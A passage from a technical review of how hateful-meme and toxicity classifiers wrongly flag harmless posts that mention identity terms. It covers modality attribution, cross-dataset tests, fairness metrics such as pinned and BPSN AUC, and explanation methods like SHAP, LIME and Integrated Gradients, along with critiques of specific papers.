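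The 18.5% may overstate the error rate because Leu and colleagues treated every photo as safe, though they note that the set was collected fairly laxly and may contain more borderline images. On MSCOCO, a standard set of everyday scenes, the same filter flagged 5.1% of the images of women and 0.8% of the images of men, still a sixfold difference. The other two filters had smaller gaps, and one had almost none on MSCOCO.

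To find out what triggered the CLIP-based filter, Leu and colleagues covered random parts of each photo and recorded how the score changed. Women's faces affected the score most. In one photo, the score depended mainly on a woman's face even though a man next to her had much more bare skin. This is probably because the sexual images in the training data mostly show women, so a female face predicts the label about as well as nudity does. Too few details of the training data are available to confirm this. The filter also flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin (8.4% against 1.9% on the web photos). If the training data causes this too, the errors fall on whichever group is common among the positive examples, which may not be the group one would expect to be disadvantaged.

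### Do words or pictures matter more?

Training classifiers on text alone and on images alone can help show which a model relies on more. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), text-only classifiers beat image-only ones on Hateful Memes. The best of these single-input classifiers reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of only 0.53, against 0.80 for the paper's own model, which receives both text and images. *MEME-Fusion@CHiPSAL 2026* (2026) also found text more useful on Nepali memes, with scores of 0.65 for text alone, 0.55 for images alone and 0.68 for the two together.

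*Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) got the opposite result with CLIP. It reports AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful meme scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. On the Hateful Memes dataset, CLIP's image network alone reached 0.80 and its text network alone reached 0.63. The paper attributes this to CLIP having some ability to read the caption printed on the image. If so, an image-only classifier could flag a meme because of a word in its caption.

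These tests show what a model can get from each modality alone, but not what it uses when it has both. To find that out, Hee and colleagues calculated gradients, which measure how fast the model's output changes when an input changes slightly. They normalized the gradients, summed them separately for image regions and words, and averaged the sums over 500 memes. For VisualBERT, the average was 7.7 for images and 3.0 for text. Three related models also had higher averages for images, but ViLBERT's were close, at 4.1 for images and 3.2 for text.

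Hee and colleagues conclude that the image contributes more than the text, but they acknowledge that this could be because each meme supplies 100 image regions and only about 14 words. Dividing the totals by those numbers gives about 0.08 per region and 0.21 per word. This calculation is rough because VisualBERT splits some words into fragments, but it suggests that a typical word contributes more than twice as much as a typical region. The per-word figure is more relevant to whether a single word such as "Islamic" can change the outcome.

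In *Text or Image?*, Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues (2024) instead used Shapley values to measure how much each word and image patch contributed to the model's output. To calculate a word's value, they hid random selections of the other words and patches, and averaged how much the output changed when the word was added to what was left. They did the same for each patch. They also cut the image into about as many patches as there were pieces of text (16 patches for 14 pieces), which avoids the imbalance in Hee and colleagues' totals. By this measure, text accounted for 83% of the prediction on average.

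In a simple comparison of Hee and colleagues' two totals for VisualBERT, text accounts for only 28%. Differences in models and methods, rather than a disagreement about memes, could explain most of the gap between 28% and 83%. VisualBERT mixes words and image regions in every layer, while the model that Aggarwal and colleagues explained runs a language model and an image-recognition network separately and joins their outputs at the end. The number of image pieces also differs. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to an input, which can be quite different from the effect of removing it. Nobody seems to have applied both methods to the same model, so we can't tell how much each of these differences matters.

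The balance can also shift a lot with the training data. When Aggarwal and colleagues added machine-written descriptions of the images to the training text, the text's share fell from 83% to 52%, though one would expect more text to increase it. They suggest that the descriptions drew the model's attention to the parts of the image they mentioned. The model's accuracy generally got worse.

Swapping parts of a meme is a more direct test than either method. Aggarwal and colleagues took 100 hateful memes of well-known figures and made harmless versions, either by changing the text or by replacing the person, for instance Anne Frank with Adolf Hitler. Their model, trained on Hateful Memes, scored a macro-F1 of 0.75 on the memes with new text but only 0.43 on those with a new person. It usually changed its label when the text was made harmless, but tended to keep its original label when only the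 picture changed. A text shortcut would produce this pattern, which leads to false positives because harmless memes stay flagged for their words.

The insensitivity to pictures in this test could partly come from a failure to recognize the people in them. To tell that a joke about Anne Frank becomes harmless when the picture shows Hitler, a model has to recognize both of them, and an ordinary image-recognition network may be unable to. Aggarwal and colleagues also tested only one type of model.

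### Memes from another dataset

A rule that depends on the quirks of one dataset should fail on another. Aggarwal and colleagues trained three kinds of model on each of three datasets and tested every version on all three. The datasets were Hateful Memes, MAMI and HarMeme, the set of COVID-19 memes in which Trump's face became a sign of harm. The macro-F1 scores for VisualBERT were as follows.

| Trained on | Tested on HarMeme | Tested on MAMI | Tested on Hateful Memes |
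|---|---|---|---|
| HarMeme | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| MAMI | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Hateful Memes | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Labeling memes by coin toss would score about 0.50 on MAMI and 0.47 on HarMeme, so several of these results are worse than guessing. In those cases, the model probably put nearly all the memes into one class. The only result clearly above chance came from training on Hateful Memes and testing on MAMI, which makes sense because Hateful Memes also contains sexist memes.

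Aggarwal and colleagues then trained BERT, a language model, on about 107,000 posts from nine text datasets and tested it on the words of the memes without the images. It scored 0.48 on HarMeme, 0.53 on MAMI and 0.52 on Hateful Memes. On average, these scores are about the same as VisualBERT's on datasets it wasn't trained on, even using the better of VisualBERT's two versions each time. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that only the text helps a classifier generalize, and that what it learns from images is specific to the training set.

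The evidence that images help little on unfamiliar memes is stronger than the evidence that text generalizes. VisualBERT had no clear advantage on those memes even though it could use the images, so what it had learned from images helped little there. But BERT scored barely above chance, which is weak evidence that text generalizes, and it had trained on far more posts than any of the meme classifiers. A fairer comparison would train the same model on the same memes with and without the images.

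This result is compatible with Hee and colleagues' gradients, because a model can rely heavily on pictures within its own dataset and gain nothing from them on other datasets, as one would expect if it had learned picture shortcuts.

An earlier test had more encouraging results. In *Memes in the Wild* (2021), Kirk and others fine-tuned CLIP on Hateful Memes and tested it on memes from Pinterest. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, the model generalized well, but the test left out the memes' text, which they consider the more informative part. This omission may have mattered less than they think if CLIP can read the words on the image.

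Newer models also do poorly on memes from a dataset they weren't trained on. In *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, Sharma and Patil (2026) trained four meme classifiers on PrideMM, a collection of about 5,000 memes about the LGBTQ+ movement, and tested them on Hateful Memes. Their AUCs were between 0.59 and 0.63. Three of the four were also tested on PrideMM, where they reached 0.81 to 0.84. The fourth, ISSUES, reached 0.60 on Hateful Memes, compared with 0.82 in *Unpacking Hateful Memes*, where it had been trained on that dataset. A badly placed cut-off can't explain the drop, as it might for Aggarwal and colleagues' F1 scores, because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. Sharma and Patil overstate their result when they write that their own model, the best of the four with an AUC of 0.63, "transfers well".

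Part of this drop comes from gaps in the training data rather than from shortcuts. A model trained only on memes about LGBTQ+ people could not have learned the insults that people use against Muslims or Black people, so it would do badly on Hateful Memes even if it had learned no shortcuts.

A model can perform well on a new dataset and still rely on shortcuts. On Stormfront posts, Ramponi and Tonelli's Twitter-trained classifier still used the helpful vocabulary it had learned, but it also still reacted to identity terms. The word "Muslim" may keep predicting hate, and causing false positives, in one dataset after another, whereas a site name like "demotivational" will probably stop working once the memes come from somewhere else.

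## Measuring the bias

Researchers usually evaluate a classifier with one score for a whole test set, and a shortcut tied to a single word barely changes that score. Dixon and colleagues tested their models on 31,866 Wikipedia comments. If "gay" is as common in them as in the training data, about 160 contain it and about 67 of those are harmless. A model could wrongly flag all 67 and lose only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

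A test set from the same source as the training data tends to have the same correlations. For example, a test set gathered the same way as MAMI's training memes would have almost no harmless memes with the word "rape" for a model to get wrong. To measure the bias, researchers need harmless posts that contain the suspect words, and they need to look at the errors on those posts separately.

### Template sentences and error rates

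Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates with a blank and filled each blank with about 50 identity terms in turn. The harmless templates include "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", and the toxic ones include "I hate all ___". This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Every term goes into the same templates, so if a model flags more of the harmless sentences with "gay" than with "Canadian", the term must be the reason.

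They then calculated the false positive rate for the whole set, $FPR$, and for the sentences with each term $t$, $FPR_t$, and added up the differences over the list of terms $T$:

$$\text{False positive equality difference} = \sum_{t \in T} \left| FPR - FPR_t \right|$$

The false positive equality difference adds up the absolute gaps between a model's overall false positive rate and its rate for each identity term. Suppose a model wrongly flags 20% of harmless sentences overall, but 40% of those with "gay", 14% of those with "Muslim" and 6% of those with "Catholic" (invented figures). The sum is 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.14 = 0.40. The false negative equality difference is the same sum for false negative rates.

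The sum measures how unequal the error rates are, regardless of how high they are. A model that flagged every harmless sentence would get a perfect score of zero, because its false positive rate would be 100% for every term. The sum also uses absolute values, so terms with unusually few false positives increase it too, as "Catholic" does by 0.14. Because the sum grows with the number of terms, it is only useful for comparing models on the same list.

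Dixon and colleagues report a total false positive equality difference of 74.13 for their original model and 52.94 for a corrected version. Each term can add at most 1 to the total, so about 50 terms could not produce these figures in a single run. They trained each model ten times and probably added up all ten runs, which would make the original model's average gap about 15 percentage points per term. The two versions had almost the same AUC on the ordinary Wikipedia test set (0.960 and 0.959), so anyone who looked only at that score would have missed the difference in bias.

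### Pinned AUC

Error rates depend on the threshold. Dixon and colleagues used the threshold at which the false positive and false negative rates on the ordinary test set were equal, but a website might choose another. AUC does not depend on the choice of threshold.

Calculating AUC separately for each group doesn't reveal the bias. Dixon and colleagues show this with simulated scores for comments containing "tall", "average" or "short". The imaginary model scores all comments with "short" higher, whether or not they are toxic. It still ranks most toxic comments above most harmless ones within each group, so the AUC is 0.93 for all three. When the groups are combined, the AUC is only 0.79, because many harmless comments with "short" score higher than toxic comments with "tall" or "average".

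The combined figure reveals a problem but not which word causes it. Dixon and colleagues therefore defined a pinned AUC for each term:

$$pAUC_t = AUC\big(s(D_t) + s(D)\big), \qquad |s(D_t)| = |s(D)|$$

Here $D$ is the set of all comments, $D_t$ is the set of comments with term $t$, and $s$ draws a sample. Half of the new set is sampled from comments with the term and half from all comments. In the example, pinned AUC is 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for each of the other two terms. The other two values are also below 0.93 because the sample from all comments includes some with "short". The differences between terms are therefore more informative than the values themselves.

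Pinned AUC works on the template sentences because half of the sentences for every term are toxic. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, who invented the measure, warn in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) that it can overstate or understate the bias if the share of toxic examples differs between groups.

The Wikipedia figures for "gay" illustrate this. Of all the pairs of one toxic and one harmless comment that AUC compares, a bias against "gay" does its damage in those where the harmless comment contains the word and the toxic one comes from the general sample. When half of each sample is toxic, these are a quarter of all pairs. But in the training comments, about 58% of those with "gay" are toxic, compared with 9.6% overall. Ignoring the few comments in the general sample that contain the word, the share of such pairs is

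$$\frac{0.42}{0.42 + 0.904} \times \frac{0.096}{0.58 + 0.096} \approx 0.32 \times 0.14 \approx 0.045$$

Only 4.5% of the pairs could reveal the bias. In another 59%, the toxic comment contains "gay" and the harmless one comes from the general sample. A model biased against the word ranks these pairs correctly, so pinned AUC could be high for the word with the worst bias. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* suggests ranking groups by pinned AUC to find the one with the most bias, but this is reliable only if the groups have similar shares of toxic comments.

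### Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, replaced pinned AUC with three separate measures. They divide comments into those that mention a group $g$ (the subgroup) and those that don't (the background), then into toxic (+) and harmless (−):

$$\text{Subgroup AUC} = AUC(D_g^- + D_g^+)$$
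$$\text{BPSN AUC} = AUC(D^+ + D_g^-)$$
$$\text{BNSP AUC} = AUC(D^- + D_g^+)$$

BPSN ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that don't, so it detects harmless comments being flagged for naming the group. BNSP ("background negative, subgroup positive") detects the opposite error, in which toxic comments about the group score too low. Subgroup AUC measures how well the model separates toxic from harmless comments about the group.

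Suppose a model gives eight comments the following scores (again invented):

| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Without "gay" | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.7 |
| With "gay" | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.9 |

Both toxic comments with "gay" score higher than both harmless ones with it, so subgroup AUC is 1. BNSP AUC is also 1. BPSN AUC is 0.75, because in one of the four pairs the harmless comment with "gay" (0.6) scores higher than the toxic comment without it (0.5). The AUC for all eight comments together is 15/16, or 0.94, which looks good. But no single threshold separates toxic from harmless comments in both groups, because one low enough to catch the toxic comment at 0.5 also flags the harmless one at 0.6.

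Borkan and colleagues found this pattern when they tested an early version of Perspective, the public toxicity classifier, on the template sentences. For "homosexual", subgroup AUC was 0.98 and BNSP AUC was 1.0, but BPSN AUC was 0.43. A BPSN AUC below 0.5 means that harmless sentences with the word scored higher than toxic sentences without it more often than not. The model would have looked nearly perfect if it had been judged only by its subgroup AUC, which compares sentences that all contain the word.

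BPSN AUC can still miss a smaller bias, as it did for "bisexual", where it was 0.97 and looked fine. Borkan and colleagues also compared harmless sentences with each other, using a measure called the average equality gap. It is zero if harmless sentences with and without the word are equally likely to have the higher score, and 0.5 if those with the word always do. The gap for "bisexual" was 0.35, so a harmless sentence with the word outscored a harmless sentence without it 85% of the time. Harmless sentences with the word scored too high, but rarely higher than toxic ones. If a platform sets a low threshold to catch as much abuse as possible, it may therefore flag more of these harmless sentences.

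Averaging over groups can also hide a low score for one group. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) reports each of the three AUCs as an average over identity terms. If one term out of 50 had a BPSN AUC of 0.43 and the rest had 1.0, the average would be 0.99.

Template sentences are also very simple. Borkan and colleagues therefore collected 1.8 million real comments with toxicity labels, and had people mark which groups were mentioned in 450,000 of them. Human readers can catch phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a list of identity terms would miss. The toxic share was 8% overall and 28% for comments that mentioned gay people. This imbalance doesn't distort BPSN AUC, because that metric uses only harmless comments that mention the group and toxic comments that don't. The real comments showed more bias than the templates did, and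 broadly the same groups had the worst scores.

### A test set of difficult memes

Templates are harder to write for memes because the suspect element can be in the picture. Rizzi and colleagues used the score $S(e)$ to select the words and image tags most strongly associated with either class in the MAMI training data. They found or made 140 memes containing these elements, half of them misogynous. One harmless meme, a joke about using a dishwasher wrongly, has the word "dishwasher" in its text and a dishwasher and a woman in its picture.

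The researchers chose memes in which no other suspect element would help the model find the correct class. A harmless meme with "dishwasher" could not also contain an element that leans toward the harmless class, such as a cat, and a misogynous meme with "dishwasher" could not contain another element that leans toward misogyny. The same restrictions applied when the element being tested leaned toward the harmless class.

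Rizzi and colleagues combined the results on these memes and on the ordinary MAMI test set in a measure called Multimodal Bias Estimation (MBE):

$$MBE = \tfrac{1}{2}\,AUC_{raw} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,AUC_{synt}$$

$AUC_{raw}$ is the AUC on MAMI's test set. $AUC_{synt}$ is the mean of two averages of the subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs, one over the suspect words and one over the tags. The published formula adds the three AUCs without dividing by three, which would allow values up to 3. All the reported values are below 1, so the sum was presumably divided. A higher MBE is better.

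Because MBE is the average of two AUCs, it can hide which of them is low. Two versions of a model by Rizzi and colleagues have almost the same MBE, 0.763 and 0.759. The first scores 0.808 on ordinary memes and 0.719 on the difficult ones, while the second scores 0.729 and 0.790. This is a large difference for judging whether a model relies on suspect words.

$AUC_{synt}$ averages many scores, so it can hide low scores on particular words or objects. The model that Rizzi and colleagues judged least biased before any correction has an $AUC_{synt}$ of 0.762, but it scores 0.50, the same as guessing, on memes with the word "whore" and 0.36 on memes whose pictures show kitchen utensils. With ten suspect words, the BPSN AUC for "dishwasher", which would show whether harmless dishwasher jokes get flagged, has a weight of only 1/120 in the MBE. If it fell from 1 to 0.4 and nothing else changed, the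 MBE would fall by 0.005.

With so few memes, the AUC for a single word or tag is also imprecise. A gap between $AUC_{raw}$ and $AUC_{synt}$ may not be due to bias, because one set may be easier to classify. When Balducci and colleagues used a similar test set, every text-only model did better on the supposedly difficult memes than on the ordinary ones, and every image-only model did worse. The text-only models had probably learned some shortcuts, so the text in these memes was probably easier to classify for some other reason. A fairer comparison would pair each supposedly difficult meme with a near-copy that lacks the suspect element.

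### An "equality of odds" figure that measures something else

Kumari and colleagues evaluate meme classifiers with Dixon's sums of error-rate differences, which they call FPRED (for false positives) and FNRED (for false negatives). They add a third figure, "equality of odds", and rank models by it, with lower values counting as fairer. The name comes from a standard definition of fairness, which requires a model to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate for every group. A model that meets this definition has an FPRED and an FNRED of zero.

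But Kumari and colleagues write that equality of odds "is achieved when FPRED = FNRED", and the values in their tables are the difference between the two:

$$EO = \left| FPRED - FNRED \right|$$

This measure is zero whenever the two sums are equal, however large they are. A model with sums of 30 and 30 would get a perfect score of 0, while a model with sums of 4 and 0 would score 4, even though the second model treats the groups far more equally.

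This affects the rankings that Kumari and colleagues published. On MAMI, the model MOMENTA has an FPRED of 23.78 and an FNRED of 29.37, while PromptHate has 10.61 and 4.83. PromptHate is much better on both, but MOMENTA has the better "equality of odds" figure, 5.60 against 5.77. On another dataset, Memotion2, their own model has larger sums than their baseline (17.9 and 14.7, against 14.6 and 10.8), yet it appears fairer because the difference between its two sums is 3.2 instead of 3.8. On MAMI, however, their model has the smallest sums of both kinds, so that result doesn't depend on the faulty figure.

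The two sums are more meaningful than their difference, but they are noisy when calculated from real memes. MAMI's test set has only 500 harmless memes. If four of them contained "dishwasher", the false positive rate for that word could only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. This random variation rarely cancels out in a sum of absolute differences, so even an unbiased model would usually score above zero.

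### Functional tests

The measures so far group posts by word or by the people they mention. A functional test instead groups them by how they use language. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the example that a classifier should label "I hate women" as hateful but not "I hate pizza".

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a set of such tests for text, based on earlier research and interviews with civil society groups. It covers 29 "functionalities", including slurs, negated statements, swearing with and without hate, and counterspeech (replies that oppose hate). Scoring each one separately can show, for example, that a model detects threats but also flags people who object to them. The overall accuracy is less useful because about 69% of the test cases are hateful, so a model that flagged everything would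 score about 69%.

In *FBHM*, Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) built a similar test for memes. They made 500 basic memes covering 25 functionalities, then produced ten versions of each that differ only in the group they refer to, such as Muslims, women, gay people or immigrants. Two thirds of the 5,000 memes are hateful, and the harmless third includes counterspeech and ironic praise.

Models that did well on older datasets did badly on this test. GPT-5-mini scored a macro-F1 of 0.74 on Hateful Memes and 0.85 on MAMI, but 0.50 here, where random guessing would score about 0.49. Pixtral, an open model from Mistral, had an accuracy of 65% and a macro-F1 of 0.42. Calling every meme hateful would give 67% and 0.40, so Pixtral must have flagged nearly all the harmless memes. Judged by accuracy alone, it would still look better than GPT-5-mini, which had 58%.

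Bhaskar and colleagues go too far when they say this drop proves that the models rely on dataset-specific shortcuts, such as biases about the groups. Some of the hateful memes replace "white" and "black" with web color codes, or hide an insult in algebra. A model that can't decode these will miss them and score lower, whether or not it is biased against a group's name.

Bhaskar and colleagues sorted the wrongly flagged memes into clusters, which were similar for GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and an open model, Qwen-3. One large cluster consisted of harmless jokes with odd capitalization that name a group, such as "DisABLED In FULL Ass SUNDAy MOde". Another was counterspeech that mentions hating a group to mock people who do. The researchers think the models gave the group's name more weight than the rest of the meme. This is plausible, but the clusters show only what the flagged memes have in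 common, not whether the same memes would have passed without the name.

The ten versions of each meme could provide better evidence. The test portion has 150 harmless memes for each group, built from the same 150 basic memes, so false positive rates can be compared directly between groups, as with Dixon's templates. The published breakdown by group instead gives macro-F1, which combines missed hate and false alarms. Two groups could have the same macro-F1 even if the model flagged most harmless memes about one and missed most hateful memes about the other.

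### When hate is rare

None of these measures gives the share of flags that are wrong, which, as with the chess comments, also depends on how common hate is. If a share $\pi$ of posts is hateful, and the classifier catches a share $TPR$ of those, then

$$\text{share of flags that are wrong} = \frac{(1-\pi)\,FPR}{(1-\pi)\,FPR + \pi\,TPR}$$

The table applies this to a million posts, using illustrative inputs. One percent of the posts are hateful, and the classifier catches 80% of them. Most hateful posts name a group, but only about 5% of harmless posts do. The false positive rate is 10% for posts that name a group and 1% for the rest.

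| | Posts that name a group | Other posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless posts | 50,000 | 940,000 | 990,000 |
| Hateful posts flagged | 4,800 | 3,200 | 8,000 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 5,000 | 9,400 | 14,400 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 51% | 75% | 64% |

Nearly two thirds of the flags are wrong, even though the classifier flags only 1.5% of harmless posts. With the same error rates on a test set that was half hateful, fewer than 2% of its flags would be wrong. If only 0.1% of posts were hateful, the low end of estimates for abuse on Twitter, about 95% of the flags would be wrong.

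Harmless posts that name a group make up about 5% of all harmless posts but 35% of the false positives. If their false positive rate fell to 1%, the rate for other harmless posts, the number of wrongly flagged posts would fall from 14,400 to 9,900. More than half of all flags would still be wrong, so removing the bias would not make it safe to delete flagged posts automatically.

The last row of the table shows that flags on posts that name a group are wrong less often than other flags (51% against 75%), because many more of those posts are hateful. A company that audited only its flagged posts might conclude that its classifier was especially reliable on posts about Muslims or gay people, even though harmless posts about either group are ten times as likely to be flagged as other harmless posts. To discover this, the company would have to sample both the harmless posts that the classifier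 flagged and those it didn't.

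## Tracing false alarms to words and image regions

Even if a classifier often flags harmless memes that contain "Islamic", the picture, another word or a combination of words could have raised the score of a particular meme. Attribution methods give each word or image region a number that estimates how much it contributed to one prediction. Some hide parts of the input and measure how the score changes, while others use the model's gradients.

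### Hiding words: SHAP and LIME

Take the caption "goat meat is very popular in Islamic countries", and suppose a classifier gives it these scores when "goat" or "Islamic" is hidden (the figures are invented, and the picture and other words stay the same):

| "goat" | "Islamic" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| hidden | hidden | 0.10 |
| shown | hidden | 0.20 |
| hidden | shown | 0.50 |
| shown | shown | 0.80 |

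The simplest method, occlusion, hides one word at a time and records how far the score falls. Hiding "Islamic" lowers the score by 0.60, and hiding "goat" lowers it by 0.30. These drops add up to 0.90, but hiding both words together lowers the score by only 0.70. The totals differ because part of the score appears only when both words are present, and occlusion counts that part twice.

SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations, avoids the double counting. It uses Shapley values, as Aggarwal and colleagues did to compare text and images. These come from game theory and divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The value for word $i$ is

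$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\Big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ words, $S$ is any selection that leaves out word $i$, and $f(S)$ is the score when only the words in $S$ are visible. If we reveal the words one by one, the fraction is the share of possible orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is the average rise in the score when word $i$ appears, taken over these orders.

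Two words can be added in only two orders. "Islamic" adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes after "goat", so its value is the average, 0.50. "Goat" adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes after "Islamic", so its value is 0.20. The two values add up to 0.70, the difference between the top and bottom rows of the table. An average Hateful Memes caption has 14 words, which gives 16,384 possible selections before counting any image regions, so in practice programs estimate the values from a sample.

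*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, which explains any classifier by approximating it near one input. LIME also hides random selections of words, but then fits a linear formula to the resulting scores, giving more weight to versions of the caption that are closer to the original. Each word's coefficient is its attribution. If the full caption has a weight of 1, the captions missing one word have 0.5, and the caption missing both has 0.1, the best fit to the table gives "Islamic" 0.56 and "goat" 0.26.

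This formula also predicts a score of −0.03 for the caption without either word, which is impossible for a probability. As *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains, one can instead fit the formula to the unbounded numbers the model computes before converting them to probabilities. But the coefficients then no longer correspond to changes in the probability. LIME also samples randomly, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies as a source of uncertainty in the explanations. Two runs on the same meme could rank the words differently.

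### Gradients and heat maps

Integrated Gradients works without hiding words, but it needs access to the model's internals. Plain gradients, like those in Hee and colleagues' comparison of text and images, can mislead because they measure only how the score responds to slight changes in the complete caption. If the score is already 0.99, a slight change to "Islamic" may have almost no effect, even if that word raised the score.

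The method therefore starts from a blank input and moves toward the real one in small steps. It averages each word's gradient over those steps and multiplies the average by the change in the word's numbers from the blank input to the real one. As with SHAP, the results add up to the difference between the scores for the real and blank inputs.

In the example, $g$ stands for "goat" and $m$ for "Islamic", and each is 0 when its word is hidden and 1 when it is visible. The simplest formula that fits the table is $0.10 + 0.10g + 0.40m + 0.20gm$. As $g$ and $m$ rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient for "Islamic" rises steadily from 0.40 to 0.60, with an average of 0.50. This average equals the word's Shapley value here, but on a real network the average gradient and the Shapley value usually differ.

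Both approaches also work on images. Researchers can cover patches of an image, as Leu and colleagues did with their filters for sexual images, or use gradients to find the regions that raise the score most. Grad-CAM, a common gradient method, displays the result as a heat map.

An attention map displays the model's self-attention weights. It can show that the word "dishwasher" attends to the image region containing a woman, but it doesn't measure how much that region changed the score.

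### Two harmless memes

Hee and colleagues used Integrated Gradients and attention to study VisualBERT and ViLBERT, a related model that processes text and image in two connected streams. They fine-tuned two versions of each model on Hateful Memes, one with extra training on captioned images. They had no labels for the official test set, so they tested on the 500 memes in the development set.

Hee and colleagues first looked at hateful memes containing known slurs, to see whether VisualBERT connects the slur to the people in the picture. In one meme that calls a woman a dishwasher, a fragment of that word had high attention weights on seven image regions showing her. But VisualBERT has 144 attention heads, each with its own set of weights, and the researchers displayed the four that showed such links best. Among that many heads, a few would probably link the word to the woman even if the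 model made no use of the link.

Hee and colleagues then examined harmless memes that VisualBERT had flagged, and presented two of them, the dishwasher and goat-meat memes. They used Integrated Gradients to score the words and attention to link them to the picture. Based on this evidence, they attribute the dishwasher error to the words together with the woman's picture, and the goat-meat error to the word "Islamic" alone.

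The goat-meat meme is the clearer mistake, but the word "Islamic" may not fully explain it. Hee and colleagues also describe a slur that accuses Muslim men of having sex with goats, and they show a hateful meme based on it. VisualBERT may have reacted to "goat" and "Islamic" together, as the classifier in the invented table partly does. The picture could also have contributed, because it can affect the score through words other than "Islamic".

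Two memes show that such errors happen, but not how common they are. Kiela and colleagues reported an accuracy of about 65% for VisualBERT on the same 500 memes. If Hee and colleagues' version did about as well, it made roughly 175 mistakes. Hee and colleagues don't report how many of these were false positives, how many contained a group's name, or how they chose the two they printed. They also don't show any harmless memes with "Islamic" that the model didn't flag. If the word raised the score just as much in those, something else must explain why the model flagged the goat-meat meme and not the others.

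Their table of class counts also appears to have its columns reversed. It lists 5,493 hateful and 3,007 harmless training memes, which would make 65% of them hateful. Kiela and colleagues give no class counts for the training set, but three later papers do. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (Lippe, Holla and colleagues, 2020) reports 3,050 hateful memes out of 8,500, or 36%. Kumari and colleagues give the same number, and Bhaskar and colleagues give 3,019.

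A model trained on mostly hateful memes would tend to predict "hateful" whatever the caption contained, and that tendency would largely explain a false positive. If only 36% of the training memes are hateful, something in the flagged meme probably raised its score.

### From single memes to a list of suspect words

To find words that cause errors throughout MAMI, Kumari and colleagues used SHAP values to see which words contributed to a trained classifier's false positives. They also ranked words by tf-idf within the misogynous class, which favors words that are frequent there but not common everywhere. From these results they chose 50 suspect terms and printed ten, including "woman", "kitchen", "rape" and "dishwasher".

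It makes sense to combine word counts with SHAP values, because the counts show which associations a model could have learned from the data and the SHAP values suggest which of these it did learn. If "kitchen" contributes to many false positives and is also unusually frequent in misogynous memes, the dataset is a likely cause, which is a stronger conclusion than explaining a single meme would support.

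But Kumari and colleagues don't explain how they combined the rankings, and some of the terms look doubtful. "Man", for example, makes up 0.50% of the misogynous class and 0.42% of the whole dataset, so it may be on the list mainly because it is a common word.

They also use the list to compare models, which could bias the comparison. If the false positives came from the baseline model's mistakes on the test memes, the list would contain too many words on which that model happened to do badly, and almost any other model would look fairer. Choosing the words on one set of memes and comparing the models on another would avoid this.

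Kumari and colleagues also apply LIME, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients to three harmless memes that the baseline flagged. They attribute the first error to "marriage" and a woman's picture, the second to "woman" and "kitchen", and the third to "domestic". They chose the memes at random, but only from those that their own model classified correctly, so errors that both models made could have other causes.

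### When attributions mislead

Different methods can give different explanations for the same prediction. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied SHAP and Integrated Gradients to a classifier trained on 20,000 online news comments. They report that SHAP concentrates on a few words, such as insults, while Integrated Gradients spreads importance across more words. It's hard to judge how far the methods disagree, because the paper's examples for each method come from different comments. In the Integrated Gradients example, a harmless comment that the model didn't flag, the word "to" gets the third-highest score, which is of little use to a moderator.

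The methods measure different things, so some disagreement is expected. For "Islamic" in the invented table, occlusion gives 0.60, LIME gives 0.56, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give 0.50. All four rank "Islamic" above "goat", and such agreement is more informative than the exact numbers.

A high attribution also doesn't prove that the flag depended on that word. Suppose "dishwasher" or "sandwich" alone raises a caption's score from 0.10 to 0.80, and both together also give 0.80. SHAP gives each word 0.35, yet the classifier would still flag the meme if only one of them were removed. Occlusion has the opposite problem and gives both words zero, because hiding one leaves the other in place.

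This may explain a puzzling result from Bhaskar and colleagues. In each of 200 memes, they covered one part at a time and recorded whether the label changed. The classifier was a version of Qwen-3 that they had fine-tuned on MAMI and then adjusted with 500 of their own memes. Of 50 harmless memes it had wrongly flagged, 31 stayed flagged whichever part they covered. The label changed only when they covered text in 2 cases, only when they covered part of the image in 7, and when they covered either one in 10.

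The test used by Bhaskar and colleagues cannot establish their conclusion that the false positives do not come from single-word triggers. The model receives each caption twice, once in the image and once as extracted text, so covering one copy may leave the word readable in the other. They also recorded only whether the label changed, so a fall in the score from 0.99 to 0.55 would count as no effect.

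Hiding words also produces captions nobody would write. Removing "Islamic" from one caption leaves "Goat meat is very popular in countries", and LIME and SHAP also use fragments such as "meat very in". The classifier has probably seen nothing like this in training, so its score may reflect the broken sentence as well as the missing word. Integrated Gradients has a similar problem, because its intermediate inputs don't correspond to any real words. But every deletion damages the sentence, so deletion can still be informative if removing "Islamic" lowers the score far more than removing other words does.

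Attention weights have the weakest connection to the score. They describe how a model mixes information within one layer, and later layers may not use the result. Hee and colleagues note that unrelated image regions often align with a marker that separates parts of the input, and that these links have little effect on the output.

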